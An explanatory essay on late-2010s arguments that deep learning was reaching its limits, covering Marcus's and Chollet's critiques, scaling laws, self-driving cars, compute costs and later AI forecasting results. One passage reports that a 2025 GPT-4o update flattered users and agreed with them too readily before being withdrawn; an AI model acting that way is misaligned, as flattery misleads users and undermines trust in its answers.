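# Was deep learning running into fundamental limits in the late 2010s? The arguments and how they fared

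## What was deep learning in 2017, and why did people ask whether it was stalling?

Deep learning is a branch of machine learning that trains neural networks with many layers, gradually adjusting the numbers inside them to reduce their errors. It became the leading approach to artificial intelligence after 2012, when a deep network won a large image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Over the next five years it also displaced older methods in speech recognition and translation. Between 2017 and 2020, a number of researchers and commentators, some of them prominent in the field, argued that the method was nearing its limits. They meant different things by this, and people on both sides often argued against claims that nobody had quite made.

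### How a network learns

A neural network transforms its input through a series of layers, using adjustable numbers called weights. MIT Technology Review's *Is AI Riding a One-Trick Pony?* (2017) uses the example of a program that decides whether a photograph shows a hot dog. A black-and-white picture of 100 by 100 pixels enters the network as 10,000 numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. Each unit in the next layer multiplies those numbers by its own set of weights, adds up the results and applies a non-linear function to the sum. The usual function in those years was max(0, z), which keeps positive sums and turns negative ones into zero. The outputs are the inputs to the next layer, and so on up to a last layer with two units, one for "hot dog" and one for "not hot dog". The weights start out random, so the network's first answers are no better than guesses.

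In supervised learning, the most common kind, people supply the right answer for every training picture, and an error function measures how far the network's output lies from it. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), three of the method's pioneers, described the next step in a review for *Nature*. For each weight, the training procedure computes how much the error would rise if that weight went up by a tiny amount, and then moves the weight a little in the opposite direction:

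new weight = old weight − η × (∂E / ∂weight)

Here E is the error and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. This method is called gradient descent, and practitioners repeat the step on small batches of examples until the average error stops falling. By 2015, networks trained this way could have hundreds of millions of weights.

Back-propagation is the calculation that makes this practical. It starts from the error at the output and works backwards through the layers, using the chain rule of calculus to find what each weight contributed. Geoffrey Hinton, who published the best-known account of it with David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams in 1986, compared it with a cruder method in an interview with Martin Ford in *Architects of Intelligence* (2018). That method is to nudge a single weight, run some examples, keep the change if the results improve, and go on to the next weight.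 It works too, but back-propagation is about a billion times faster in a network with a billion weights. Back-propagation does, however, require every step in the chain to be smooth enough to have a slope. François Chollet, a Google engineer who had written Keras, a popular software library for building networks, called this "a significant constraint" in *The limitations of deep learning* (2017).

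Two designs dominated. Convolutional networks were the standard choice for images. Connecting each of the 10,000 pixels above to each of 3,000 units in the next layer would take 30 million weights. A convolutional network needs far fewer because each unit takes its input from a small patch of the picture, and many units share the same few weights. This sharing also lets a detector for a vertical edge work equally well in any part of the frame. Recurrent networks were the usual choice for text and speech, which come as sequences of varying length. A recurrent network takes in one word or sound at a time, together with its own previous state, so earlier items can affect later outputs.

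In reinforcement learning, a program acts, for instance in a video game, and receives a numerical reward such as the score. Training makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. The network can be much the same as before, mapping pixels to joystick positions, but it learns without labels giving the right position, and the reward may arrive long after the action that led to it.

### What a test score measures

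A network with enough weights can memorise its training examples. To find out whether it has learned anything more, researchers set some of the data aside during training and test the network on it afterwards. The score on this held-out test set measures generalisation, or how well the network performs on cases outside the training data.

Researchers usually make the split by shuffling one pool of data and dividing it at random. The test pictures are new to the network, but they come from the same sources as the training pictures, with the same categories in about the same proportions. A high score is therefore good evidence about how the network will do on further pictures from that pool, but weak evidence about pictures taken in other places or for other purposes, which the test didn't include. The usual term for test cases that differ systematically from the training data is "out of distribution".

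*Expressivity, Trainability, and Generalization in Machine Learning* (2017), a blog post by the Google researcher Eric Jang, makes the same distinction. Jang called generalisation "weak" when the test data differ from the training data only by small perturbations, and "strong" when the shift is large. For supervised learning, Jang rated weak generalisation as "getting there" and strong generalisation as "hard", and for reinforcement learning rated both as "mega-hard". Jang presented these ratings as personal opinions, but they show that a researcher enthusiastic about deep learning could believe in November 2017 that it did well on familiar data and badly on unfamiliar data.

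### What it had achieved

The 2012 breakthrough came on ImageNet, a collection of photographs that a program has to sort into about a thousand categories. Hinton and two students at Toronto trained a convolutional network with 60 million weights on roughly a million labelled examples, and by Hinton's account it had almost half the error rate of the best rival systems. Hinton told Ford that the rest of the computer-vision community switched to deep learning within two years. Speech recognition had begun to change a little earlier. Toronto students showed in 2009 that deep networks recognised speech better, then took the idea to IBM, Microsoft and Google as interns, and by 2012 a version was running on Android phones. Google began moving its translation service to recurrent networks in 2016. In 2015 DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google had bought, reported that a single reinforcement-learning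 system matched or beat human experts on many Atari video games without being given the rules. In March 2016 its program AlphaGo, which combined deep networks with a search through possible moves, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one.

The best networks eventually got below 4 per cent "top-5" error on ImageNet, the share of images for which the right label was not among a network's top five guesses. Some people then announced that computer vision was solved. Chollet (2016), in an answer on Quora, objected that it certainly was not, and thought that most people who extrapolated this way did not work on deep learning themselves.

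### The mood of late 2017

Optimists had a rule of thumb from Andrew Ng, who had founded the Google Brain research team and was then running AI at the Chinese company Baidu: if a typical person can do a mental task with less than a second of thought, AI can probably automate it now or in the near future. Ng (2016) offered executives this rule in *What Artificial Intelligence Can and Can’t Do Right Now*, while warning them that nearly all recent progress was of one type, in which a system takes an input A and quickly produces a simple response B. Such systems needed huge amounts of data, such as tens of thousands of hours of transcribed audio for a speech recogniser, and Ng saw "no clear path yet" to anything approaching broader intelligence. In a talk covered by the Stanford Graduate School of Business, in *Andrew Ng: Why AI Is the New Electricity*, Ng again called AI "extremely limited"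 compared with human intelligence. Critics quoted the rule as an example of hype, but it covered only quick judgements, such as whether a car is about to hit a pedestrian, and not tasks that take a person an hour.

The most startling doubt came from Hinton. On 15 September 2017 the news site Axios reported that Hinton was "deeply suspicious" of back-propagation, the method that had made deep learning work. An extract of the report in Slashdot's *Artificial Intelligence Pioneer Says We Need To Start Over* (2017) quotes Hinton as saying, "My view is throw it all away and start again." Other scientists at the same conference disagreed and expected back-propagation to keep a central role. The remark spread widely, but it deserves less weight than it got. Hinton later said of back-propagation, "I don't think we should get rid of it," and told Ford that the report had lost the context. By Hinton's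 account, the conversation was about whether the brain uses back-propagation, and if it doesn't, whatever it does use would be worth trying in machines.

Hinton did criticize convolutional networks that autumn, writing with Sara Sabour and Nicholas Frosst that they might face "exponential inefficiencies that may lead to their demise". Convolution can handle an object that moves across the picture, but it has no built-in way to handle one that turns or tilts. Engineers would have to add either feature detectors or labelled pictures for every combination of viewing angles. With ten settings for each kind of change, two kinds produce a hundred combinations and four produce ten thousand.

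Two weeks after the Axios report, MIT Technology Review asked whether researchers had "wrung nearly all we can out of backprop", and suggested that the boom might be the end of a revolution rather than its beginning. The article's evidence was mostly anecdotal. For example, a captioning program that had correctly described a pile of doughnuts on a table then described a girl brushing her teeth as a boy holding a baseball bat. But the age of the method also supported the article's case, since the central idea was more than thirty years old and what had changed since was largely computing power and data.

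In December 2017, the Google researcher Ali Rahimi said in an award lecture at NIPS, the field's main annual conference, that machine learning had become a form of "alchemy" because its practitioners could not explain why their techniques worked. The audience gave him a 40-second ovation, *Science* reported in May 2018. Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, called the charge insulting and wrong in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*. He argued that engineering has nearly always come before theory, as the telescope came before optics and the steam engine before thermodynamics. He also thought the attitude dangerous, because a preference for methods with mathematical guarantees had once led researchers to abandon neural networks for more than ten years even though they worked.

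Both sides were nervous partly because neural networks had fallen from favour twice before. The first time was after 1969, when Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that networks with only an input and an output layer could compute very little. The second was in the 1990s, when back-propagation turned out, in Hinton's words to Ford, to be "just pretty good". By the late 2010s some commentators were predicting another "AI winter", a collapse of funding and interest after disappointed hopes.

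Rahimi's complaint, though, was that deep learning was poorly understood, and a poorly understood method can still improve every year. The lack of theory affected the debate indirectly, because nobody could calculate in advance where the method would stop improving. Both sides had to argue from trends and from experiments on the systems of the day.

On 18 December 2017, Chollet wrote that for most problems where deep learning had brought transformative improvement, including vision and speech, "we've entered diminishing returns territory in 2016-2017". The next month, the psychologist Gary Marcus of New York University quoted that sentence at the start of a long critique, *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (Marcus, 2018). It set out ten concerns about deep learning and suggested that the method "may well be approaching a wall".

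### Three claims under one word

A wall, a plateau and diminishing returns are different things, and the word "limit" covered at least three claims that need different evidence.

One is that **progress is slowing**. Chollet made this claim in December 2017, but only about the problems on which deep learning had already done best. One can test it by plotting scores on a fixed benchmark year by year, but the plot is easy to misread. A program with 4 per cent error can gain at most four more points, and some of those are out of reach for any method because some pictures are ambiguous or mislabelled. Even Filip Piekniewski, whose VentureBeat essay *The AI winter is well on its way* was among the most pessimistic of its kind, granted that the ImageNet challenge was effectively solved between 2012 and 2017, so a slowdown there could also reflect success. A slowdown on tasks where systems still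 did badly, or a failure to open up new tasks, would be far stronger evidence.

Another claim is that **further progress will cost too much**. Hinton's worry about viewing angles belongs here. What bears on it is a curve that relates error to data or computing power, together with the price of both and the willingness of somebody to pay. Such a curve existed by the time Chollet and Marcus wrote. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, trained networks at Baidu for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition on larger and larger slices of the same data, roughly doubling the slice each time. The experiments used about 50 years of processor time on graphics chips. In all four areas the error followed a power law,

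error = α × m^β

where m is the number of training examples, α is a constant for the problem, and β is a negative number that sets how steeply the error falls. Halving the error then takes 2^(1/|β|) times as much data. Theory had mostly predicted a β of −0.5 or −1, and at −0.5 the factor is four. The measured values usually lay between −0.07 and −0.35. At −0.35 the factor is about 7, at the −0.128 found for translation it is about 225, and at −0.07 it is about 20,000. Better designs lowered the whole curve but left its steepness as it was.

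As long as the power law holds, each doubling of the data cuts the translation error by the same 8 or 9 per cent, so there is no limit in that range. But someone who adds a fixed amount of data each year will see smaller and smaller gains, and may well conclude that the method is exhausted when doubling the data each year would still bring steady gains. Hestness and colleagues did expect the curve to flatten eventually, at an irreducible error that no amount of data removes. Their experiments could not settle how soon that would matter, or whether anyone would pay for the doublings before then.

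The boldest claim is that **deep learning cannot acquire some abilities at any scale**. Chollet also made this claim in May 2017, writing that deep learning could not master tasks that require reasoning, such as programming or doing science, "no matter how much data you throw at them". Jang's headings suggest three possible reasons. A network of practical size might be unable to represent the solution, gradient descent might fail to find it, or training might find something that fits the examples but fails on everything else. Chollet asserted versions of all three. On the first, Marcus conceded that in principle, with infinite data and computing power, there might be little need for any other technique, but he rested his case on the fact that real data are finite. His argument brings the claim about ability closer to the one about resources, because a skill that needs exponentially more examples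 is, for practical purposes, beyond the method's reach.

A failure is weak evidence of inability in this sense, because a network a hundred times larger might succeed. A score that stays flat as the network and its training data grow is stronger evidence. A proof would be stronger still, though Minsky and Papert's proof for two-layer networks did not carry over to deeper ones. A single success can refute a claim of inability if the test cases are different enough from the training data to require the ability in question, and if the success comes from the kind of system the critic had in mind. Chollet wrote of "current deep learning techniques", so the two sides would still disagree about whether a program counted if it succeeded by using a new form of training or an added search procedure.

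## What did the critics say deep learning could not do?

The two most influential general critiques came from Marcus, a psychologist, and Chollet, an engineer. Marcus asked whether networks could do things that children do with language, while Chollet started from the mathematics of the networks.

### Marcus's ten concerns

Marcus listed ten challenges for the deep learning systems of the day:

1. They need huge amounts of data. A person who hears that a "schmister" is a sister over 10 but under 21 can use the word at once, whereas deep learning works best with thousands, millions or even billions of examples.
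2. What they learn is shallow and transfers poorly. A program that played the video game Breakout well failed when researchers changed the height of the paddle.
3. They have no natural way to deal with hierarchical structure, such as a clause inside another clause. Recurrent networks had just failed a test of recombining known words in new ways.
4. They struggle with inferences that go beyond what a text states.
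5. They are opaque. A network has millions or billions of weights, and none carries a label that a person could interpret.
6. Their designers seldom build in what people already know. A network that predicted how towers of blocks fall had to approximate Newton's laws from pixels.
7. They do not inherently distinguish causes from correlations. Height and vocabulary rise together in children, but growing taller teaches nobody new words.
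8. They presume a largely stable world. The rules of Go never change, while politics and economics change constantly.
9. Their answers are good approximations that nobody can fully trust. One network took a 3D-printed turtle for a rifle.
10. They are difficult to engineer with, because success in one set of circumstances guarantees little about the next.

The phrase "thus far" appears in nine of Marcus's ten headings, all but the one about a stable world. Marcus also wrote that nothing was wrong with the underlying mathematics and that nobody needed to abandon deep learning. He was bolder in places, writing that commonsense problems "essentially lie outside the scope of what deep learning is appropriate for". Still, most of the list describes the systems of January 2018, and a later system could overcome those limits without proving him wrong about the earlier ones.

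### The network that answered 14

Marcus thought many of these troubles had a common source, which he had identified twenty years earlier in a dispute about whether simple neural networks could explain how people learn language. In *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, Marcus (1998) treated each input as a list of features that are either on or off. A network's "training space" contains every input whose feature values all appeared somewhere in training, even if that exact input never did. Suppose the training inputs are 101 and 011. The input 111 is new, but a 1 has already appeared in each of the three positions, so 111 lies inside the training space. If every training input had ended in 0, an input ending in 1 would lie outside it. Marcus called generalisation within the space interpolation and generalisation beyond it extrapolation. He claimed that the usual networks could often interpolate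 but could not extrapolate.

Marcus's example was the identity function, f(x) = x, which returns whatever number goes in. In 1997 he trained small networks on it, with one input unit and one output unit for each binary digit. For 12, which is 1100 in binary, the units for eight and four were on and the units for two and one were off. He trained the networks only on even numbers, which all end in 0 in binary. They learned to copy those numbers and could also copy some even numbers that were not in the training set, such as 6 and 14. They failed on all the odd numbers. Given 15 (1111), a network output 14 (1110).

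The reason lies in the rule that back-propagation uses to change the weights. For a connection from a hidden unit to an output unit, Marcus gave it in this form:

change in weight = η × (t − y) × y(1 − y) × h

Here h is the activation of the hidden unit, y is the activation of the output unit, t is its target, and η is the step size. Activations lie between 0 and 1. The output unit for the ones digit has a target of 0 in every training example, so t − y is always negative and the rule only lowers the weights that feed the unit. If the output unit starts at 0.5, the hidden unit is at 0.8 and η is 0.1, the first weight change is 0.1 × (−0.5) × 0.25 × 0.8 = −0.01. After many steps, the output stays near 0 almost regardless of the input.

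The output units for the eights, fours and twos have learned to copy their digits, but this does not help the ones unit, because the learning rule for one output unit contains no term for any other. The change in a weight leaving an input unit is also proportional to that unit's activation. The ones input is 0 throughout training, so its outgoing weights keep their random starting values. Extra hidden layers do not help, since each output unit still has to learn its own last step, and neither does any number of extra examples of the same kind.

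*Relations between Variables*, a chapter of Marcus's book *The Algebraic Mind* (2003), described a test of whether the network failed only because it lacked experience with the missing digit. A network first learned to invert all sixteen four-digit binary numbers, turning each 1 into a 0 and each 0 into a 1. It then learned to copy numbers, but only from examples that ended in 0. It still could not copy 1111, although the last digit had been both 0 and 1 many times during the first task.

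Marcus acknowledged that the answer 14 is not wrong in any absolute sense. "Copy the other digits and write 0 at the end" fits the training examples as well as "copy everything". But he argued that people choose the second rule, as the adults he asked informally did consistently. He liked the identity function as a test because every new input requires a new output, so a learner cannot succeed by recalling old answers.

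Infants seem to have a similar ability. In an experiment by Marcus and three colleagues, seven-month-olds listened for two minutes to syllables in a pattern such as "ga na ga" and "li ti li". They then heard entirely new syllables. They looked longer at a flashing light when the new syllables broke the pattern ("wo fe fe") than when the syllables followed it ("wo fe wo").

### How much the experiment proved

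Many readers in 2018 ridiculed the even-and-odd exercise. Mitchell, Minervini and colleagues (2018) took it seriously in *Extrapolation in NLP* and found it "surprisingly easy to solve". In their test with five-digit numbers, a plain single-layer network had a mean squared error of 0.99 on the odd numbers, and each of four altered versions had an error below 0.0001.

One version swapped the codes, giving the network a 1 wherever the number had a 0. The digit that never varied was now always on, so the network could learn its weight, but the authors called this a "cheap hack" that would fail if more than one digit stayed fixed. Another version put a general constraint on the weights and had the same weakness. A third used convolution, which shares weights across digits, so whatever the network learned about the eights digit also applied to the ones digit. The fourth turned the digits into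 a single quantity before any learning began.

Marcus had described something close to the fourth solution himself. He wrote that a network with one unit for the whole number needs only one connection, with a weight of 1.0, to copy any number. He rejected the simple claim that networks of this family cannot represent rules. But he thought the single-unit network had an algebraic rule built into its wiring, so it was no evidence that a mind could do without such rules. He also conceded in 2018 that convolution solves one class of similar problems, in which an object keeps its identity when it moves.

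Mitchell and colleagues did not think they had refuted him. They called the difficulty pervasive in machine learning and showed it in a language task, where a network had to judge whether one sentence contradicted another. The network correctly identified 85.9 per cent of the contradictions in the test set. When they swapped the two sentences in each pair, which does not change the correct answer, its accuracy fell to 78.1 per cent. A version with this symmetry built in scored 85.2 per cent on the swapped pairs.

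The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich made a more radical objection on Twitter. He wrote that no method extrapolates, and that apparent extrapolation is interpolation in a representation that makes the old and new cases look the same. Mitchell and colleagues answered that Edmond Halley had used Newton's law of gravity in 1705 to predict a comet's return decades ahead. Dietterich could reply that Newton's law is such a representation. But success would then depend on finding the right representation, and in all four of the successful networks, researchers who already knew the answer supplied it.

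Later work narrowed the claim further. *Generalizing Outside the Training Set* (2020) examines a related task, telling a doubled letter from a mixed pair when the letters are new. It proves mathematically that a broad class of learning algorithms, including deep feedforward networks with back-propagation, cannot do this if each letter has its own unit. The networks partly succeed if the letters share units. *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap* (2021) adds that the inputs and outputs of such a network are separate spaces, so there need not be a single, unambiguous identity function between them. People find the task easy because the correspondence between the digits is obvious to them, and a designer can give a network that correspondence too. Marcus had by then granted, in *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), that "any number of solutions can be hacked together"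 for this one case, but he insisted that the wider problem remained.

Marcus established a limit for networks that combine one way of coding the inputs, one kind of wiring and one training rule. The argument is very strong for that combination, but much weaker for deep learning in general, because researchers can change all three. Marcus supported the general claim with failures of systems of the time in vision, language and games, but those failures could have other causes.

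### Chollet's geometric argument

In his May 2017 Keras blog post *The limitations of deep learning*, Chollet started from the fact that a network works only on vectors, which are lists of numbers that can be pictured as points in a space. A photograph or a sentence becomes a point in one space, and the right answer is a point in another. Each layer applies a simple geometric transformation, and together the layers form a very complicated one. Chollet compared this to uncrumpling a ball of paper one small movement at a time.

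The next premise is that back-propagation requires a smooth transformation, which training fits to individual examples. Between two nearby examples, a smooth transformation will probably give a sensible answer, but far from all the examples it could do almost anything. A network therefore needs a dense sample of the cases it will have to handle.

Chollet's last premise is that most programs one might want to learn either cannot be expressed as a smooth reshaping of this kind, or would need one that is too complex to learn or for which no data exist. He called even sorting a list "tremendously difficult" for a deep network, and said that adding layers and training data would only "superficially palliate" the problem.

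Chollet called what deep networks can do "local generalization", which means adapting to new situations that stay very close to past data. People are also capable of what he called "extreme generalization", adapting to radically new situations with little or no new data. His example was landing a rocket on the moon. A deep network would need thousands or even millions of trial launches to find the right launch parameters, because the trials would have to cover the possible settings densely. People can work out a physical model and succeed in one or a few attempts. Similarly, a network learning to cross a city on foot would have to be fatally hit by cars many thousands of times before it learned to avoid them, and would have to relearn most of what it knew in the next city.

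The rocket comparison is somewhat unfair, because the engineers start with centuries of physics and the network starts with random weights. A fairer comparison would use a network that had already learned a great deal about the world before its first launch. Chollet's examples don't include such a network, although he expected future systems to reuse what they had learned on earlier tasks.

Smoothness also does not imply a need for dense samples. The function f(x) = x is smooth, and the one-connection network that Marcus described can learn it from a handful of examples and then apply it to numbers of any size. Many smooth functions can fit the same examples, and a network's behaviour far from its data depends on which of them its structure and training tend to produce. For the large networks of 2017 that was mostly unknown, so the geometric picture made local generalisation plausible but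 did not prove that nothing better was possible.

Chollet nevertheless worded his claim much more strongly than Marcus. Marcus's "thus far" left open how later systems would perform, but Chollet's "no matter how much data" implied that a network of the same kind would keep failing as its training data grew. In his companion post, *The future of deep learning* (2017), he also applied his analysis to every training method, including reinforcement learning and self-supervised learning, in which the labels come from the data themselves. He allowed recurrent networks only a small advantage, because they apply their transformation in a loop.

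### What they wanted instead

Marcus wanted to keep deep learning as one tool among many, "a power screwdriver" to be used alongside hammers and wrenches. He mainly proposed hybrid systems, in which deep learning would handle perception and symbolic programs would handle inference and abstraction. An equation such as f = ma works for values that nobody has put into it before, but his networks could not generalize in this way to odd numbers. He admitted that symbolic systems had often proved brittle too, but most of them dated from a time with far less data and computing power.

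He also wanted more ideas from psychology, especially about what infants know from birth and how people acquire common sense and follow a story. He asked for harder tests, such as having a program watch an arbitrary video and answer open questions about the characters' motives. Other tests could have a program learn one shooting game and then play another better because of it, or control a robot that assembles IKEA shelves from the instructions.

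Marcus was less enthusiastic about Hinton and LeCun's preferred remedy, learning from unlabelled data, for example by predicting the next frame of a film. He called this useful but "no advance" towards open-ended inference. He thought the resulting systems would still need a lot of data and lack explicit variables. This judgement was one of his more open to challenge, because large language models soon developed from the same idea, learning by predicting the next piece of text.

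Chollet also wanted a mixture, though he hoped that machines would learn nearly all of it. *The future of deep learning* describes models that resemble computer programs, with loops, conditional branches, variables and long-term memory, alongside ordinary network layers for pattern recognition. Such models would mostly not be smooth, so training them would take some form of search as well as back-propagation. When a system wrote similar pieces of program for several tasks, it would store a general version in a shared library for reuse. Chollet cited AlphaGo as an early example, but one in which expert programmers had written the search by hand. He called the whole post "completely speculative".

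### Opacity, a changing world and reliable engineering

Three of Marcus's concerns are more about whether people can rely on a network after it has learned than about which skills it can learn. He was tentative about opacity, the problem that nobody can see how a network works. Marcus wrote that this might not matter if a system is robust and self-contained, but it could matter a great deal when engineers have to debug a larger system around it, or when a doctor wants to know the grounds for a diagnosis.

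Researchers have since learned to partly explain how large networks reach their answers. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) traced the steps inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, internal features representing Texas led it to Austin. When the researchers replaced those features with ones for California, the answer changed to Sacramento. This is far more than anyone could do with a large network in 2018. But the method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so most of the model's behaviour remained unexplained.

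The worry that deep learning would struggle in a changing world has held up less well. Marcus's example was Google Flu Trends, which estimated the spread of flu from web searches. It did well at first and then missed the peak of the 2013 season. He expected deep learning to have the same difficulty with politics and economics. Forecasting contests are a good test of this because nobody can train a model on the outcomes of events that have not happened yet.

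The Metaculus Cup, run by the website Metaculus, is a forecasting contest open to both people and programs. In summer 2025, a program built by Metaculus came 37th among the 51 entrants who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported that on 20 August 2026 a program was in first place and AI systems held five of the top ten positions. De Neufville works with a company that builds such systems, but had written the year before that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. AI systems finished first and second in September, AFP reported, and none had won the Cup before.

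Metaculus also compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best programs. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) put the professionals ahead by 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily explain. They had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still scored higher than every program. On a separate test, the Forecasting Research Institute found in July 2026 that AI models had "likely reached parity" with superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of prediction.

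The winning systems can look up what has changed since their training ended, so these results do not show that a network's weights keep up with events. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, explained that such a forecaster is usually a general model like ChatGPT or Claude inside a "scaffold", a program that takes it through a long research process with various tools. Marcus's argument applied to a network that repeats a fixed relation between inputs and outputs, as Google Flu Trends did, and it still holds for one that nobody updates. But it failed as a prediction that deep learning would do badly in politics and economics. Forecasting may also have limits that neither people nor AI can cross. Jutarnji list's *Stižu superprognostičari* (2026), a Croatian version of a report from *The Economist*, presents this as the key question.

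The engineering concern has held up best. Marcus repeated the researcher Léon Bottou's point that aircraft designers build complex systems from simpler ones with guaranteed performance, while machine learning offers no comparable guarantees. He also cited a team at Google that had called machine learning "the high-interest credit card of technical debt", because it is easy to get a system working but hard to be sure it will keep working with new data.

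OpenAI had this problem in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and agreed with them far too readily, and the company withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI, the update had done well in offline evaluations and in a trial with a small share of users. None of the evaluations before release specifically measured flattery, and several changes that had each looked beneficial may have combined to cause the behavior.

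The forecasting systems of 2026 are more impressive as engineering, but they also come with no guarantees. They match the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) wrote that researchers still had to learn how performance declines on other kinds of question, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

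## Was progress slowing, and would the cost of computing stop it?

Marcus and Chollet argued mainly from how networks learn. Other critics argued from the state of the research, which they thought was slowing. The computer-vision researcher Filip Piekniewski (2018), in *AI winter is well on its way*, saw signs of decline in the returns on larger models, the troubles of self-driving cars and the behaviour of the big companies. He expected a collapse, "perhaps sooner rather than later".

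### Bigger networks and quieter researchers

By 2018 there were probably models a thousand times larger than AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012. Piekniewski asked whether they were a thousand times as capable, or even a hundred. His evidence came from a graph in OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, published earlier that month, which showed the compute, or number of arithmetic operations, used to train well-known systems. By OpenAI's estimates, the later image networks VGG and ResNet needed about 17 and 20 times as much as AlexNet. Piekniewski thought accuracy had more or less levelled off with those networks. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero used vastly more compute, but much of it went into simulated games that produced its training data. Outside games, he argued, extra compute "does not buy much" without far more data.

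There is no unit for measuring whether one image classifier is a thousand times as capable as another. Still, he was roughly right about images, where large increases in compute were bringing small gains. But he wrongly assumed that only simulated games could supply so much data. The internet held an enormous amount of text, and language models could learn from it without anyone labelling it.

His evidence about the companies was much weaker. He pointed out that Andrew Ng had posted 0.26 tweets a day so far in 2018, down from 0.80 in 2016. But Piekniewski's own figure for 2015 was 0.32, and AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol a few months after that. He also cited Yann LeCun's move from head of research at Facebook to chief AI scientist, and said DeepMind had shown nothing "breathtaking" since AlphaGo Zero, which was then seven months old. Piekniewski admitted that he was reading "body language". He compared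 an AI winter to a stock market crash, which is almost certain to come eventually but impossible to date. That prediction is hard to refute, though eight years of rising investment count against it.

### Self-driving cars

Piekniewski called self-driving cars "by far the biggest blow" to deep learning's reputation. The chip company Nvidia had promoted "end-to-end" driving, in which a single network turns camera images directly into driving commands. Its test car could not go ten miles without a human taking over, according to the previous year's reports to California authorities. Tesla had promised a coast-to-coast drive and not delivered it. An Uber test car in Arizona had killed a pedestrian after its software spent seconds trying to classify what was in front of it.

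Piekniewski's explanation was that a driving command contains very little information compared with a camera image, so a network that learns only from the commands gets little guidance and easily picks up accidental patterns. He proposed training networks to predict their whole sensory input as well as the action. Language models later got much of their ability from a related kind of training, though Piekniewski had a different design in mind.

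He was right that the companies' timetables were badly wrong. Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi company, Cruise, in 2024. But the cars improved. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. By 2025 it also operated in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, and its cars had driven more than 100 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo's own researchers compared the first 56.7 million of those miles with human driving in the same places, and found that its cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes that caused serious injury.

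Waymo's cars use lidar, radar and detailed maps as well as neural networks, so their success is little evidence that end-to-end driving works from cameras alone. Tesla adopted an end-to-end network in 2024, but in 2025 the cars it sold to the public still needed an attentive driver. The setbacks of 2018 are good evidence that reliability in rare situations takes many years of engineering, but not that progress had stopped.

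### A feeling of plateau

In January 2020 the BBC's *Researchers* asked whether AI was on the cusp of another winter. Verena Rieser, a professor at Heriot-Watt University, described "a general feeling of plateau". Katja Hofmann of Microsoft thought the field was entering a new phase, and the roboticist Noel Sharkey liked the term "AI autumn". Koray Kavukcuoglu of DeepMind disagreed, saying researchers were "only just scratching the surface". These were impressions, and much of the discussion was about hype and the distant goal of human-level AI, so they don't show how fast systems were improving.

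Two studies from the same year offered firmer evidence. *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?* (Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 81 papers on pruning, which removes weights from a trained network to make it smaller and reduce the computation it needs. Pruning worked, often with little or no loss of accuracy. But the papers used 195 different combinations of dataset and network, so nobody could tell whether pruning methods had improved. More than a quarter of the papers did not compare their method with any other pruning method, and later methods did not consistently beat earlier ones.

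Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020), in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, made the missing comparison between old and new methods in another area, metric learning. This trains a network to place similar pictures close together, which is useful for image search and face verification. Papers had claimed to more than double the performance of a standard method from 2006. Musgrave and colleagues gave every method the same network, the same picture preparation and equally careful tuning. On a set of bird photographs, the 2006 method found a picture of the right class 68.1 per cent of the time, and the best of the 2019 methods did so 67.7 per cent of the time. On cars, the best newer method beat the 2006 method by nearly four points. Some of the claimed progress had come from switching to a stronger network, and some researchers had used the test set to choose their settings.

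Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Ever Live Up to Its Hype?* cited a similar report in *Science* that core progress had "stalled in some fields". The critics had a good case in those fields. But both studies also suggest that the real gains came from better networks. Blalock and colleagues found that switching to a better network design generally helped more than pruning, and Musgrave and colleagues credited deep networks with dramatic improvements in nearly every part of computer vision.

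If there was a wider plateau in 2019, it was short. OpenAI published its language model GPT-3 four months after the BBC's report. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index of ability. Its *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the leading models have gained 14 points a year on this index since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Models without reasoning training had gained 6 points a year.

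### How long could anyone keep paying?

OpenAI was more hopeful than Piekniewski about the same graph. Between AlexNet in 2012 and AlphaGo Zero in 2017, the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold, doubling every 3.4 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. Better chips explained part of this growth, but it came mostly from researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them. The largest runs used hardware that cost a few million dollars, while the world spent about a trillion dollars a year on hardware. OpenAI accepted that cost would eventually end the trend, but cautioned against being confident that this would happen soon.

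Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, estimated when the money would run out. Compute was growing tenfold in slightly less than a year, while the price of a given amount fell tenfold only every 4 to 12 years. By Carey's calculation, the cost of the largest experiment was therefore growing tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. (His formula contains a slip. The correct range is about 1.05 to 1.3 years, which brings his limits forward by a few months.)

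Carey started from a cost of about $10 million for AlphaGo Zero. A company willing to spend $20 billion, about the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google, on one experiment could follow the trend for 3.5 to 4.5 years. The US government could follow it for five or six years if it spent 1 per cent of national income, as it had on the Manhattan Project. New hardware that made computing a thousand times cheaper would add another three or four years. Carey presented these as upper bounds, since the trend could also end if AI research proved less useful than people hoped.

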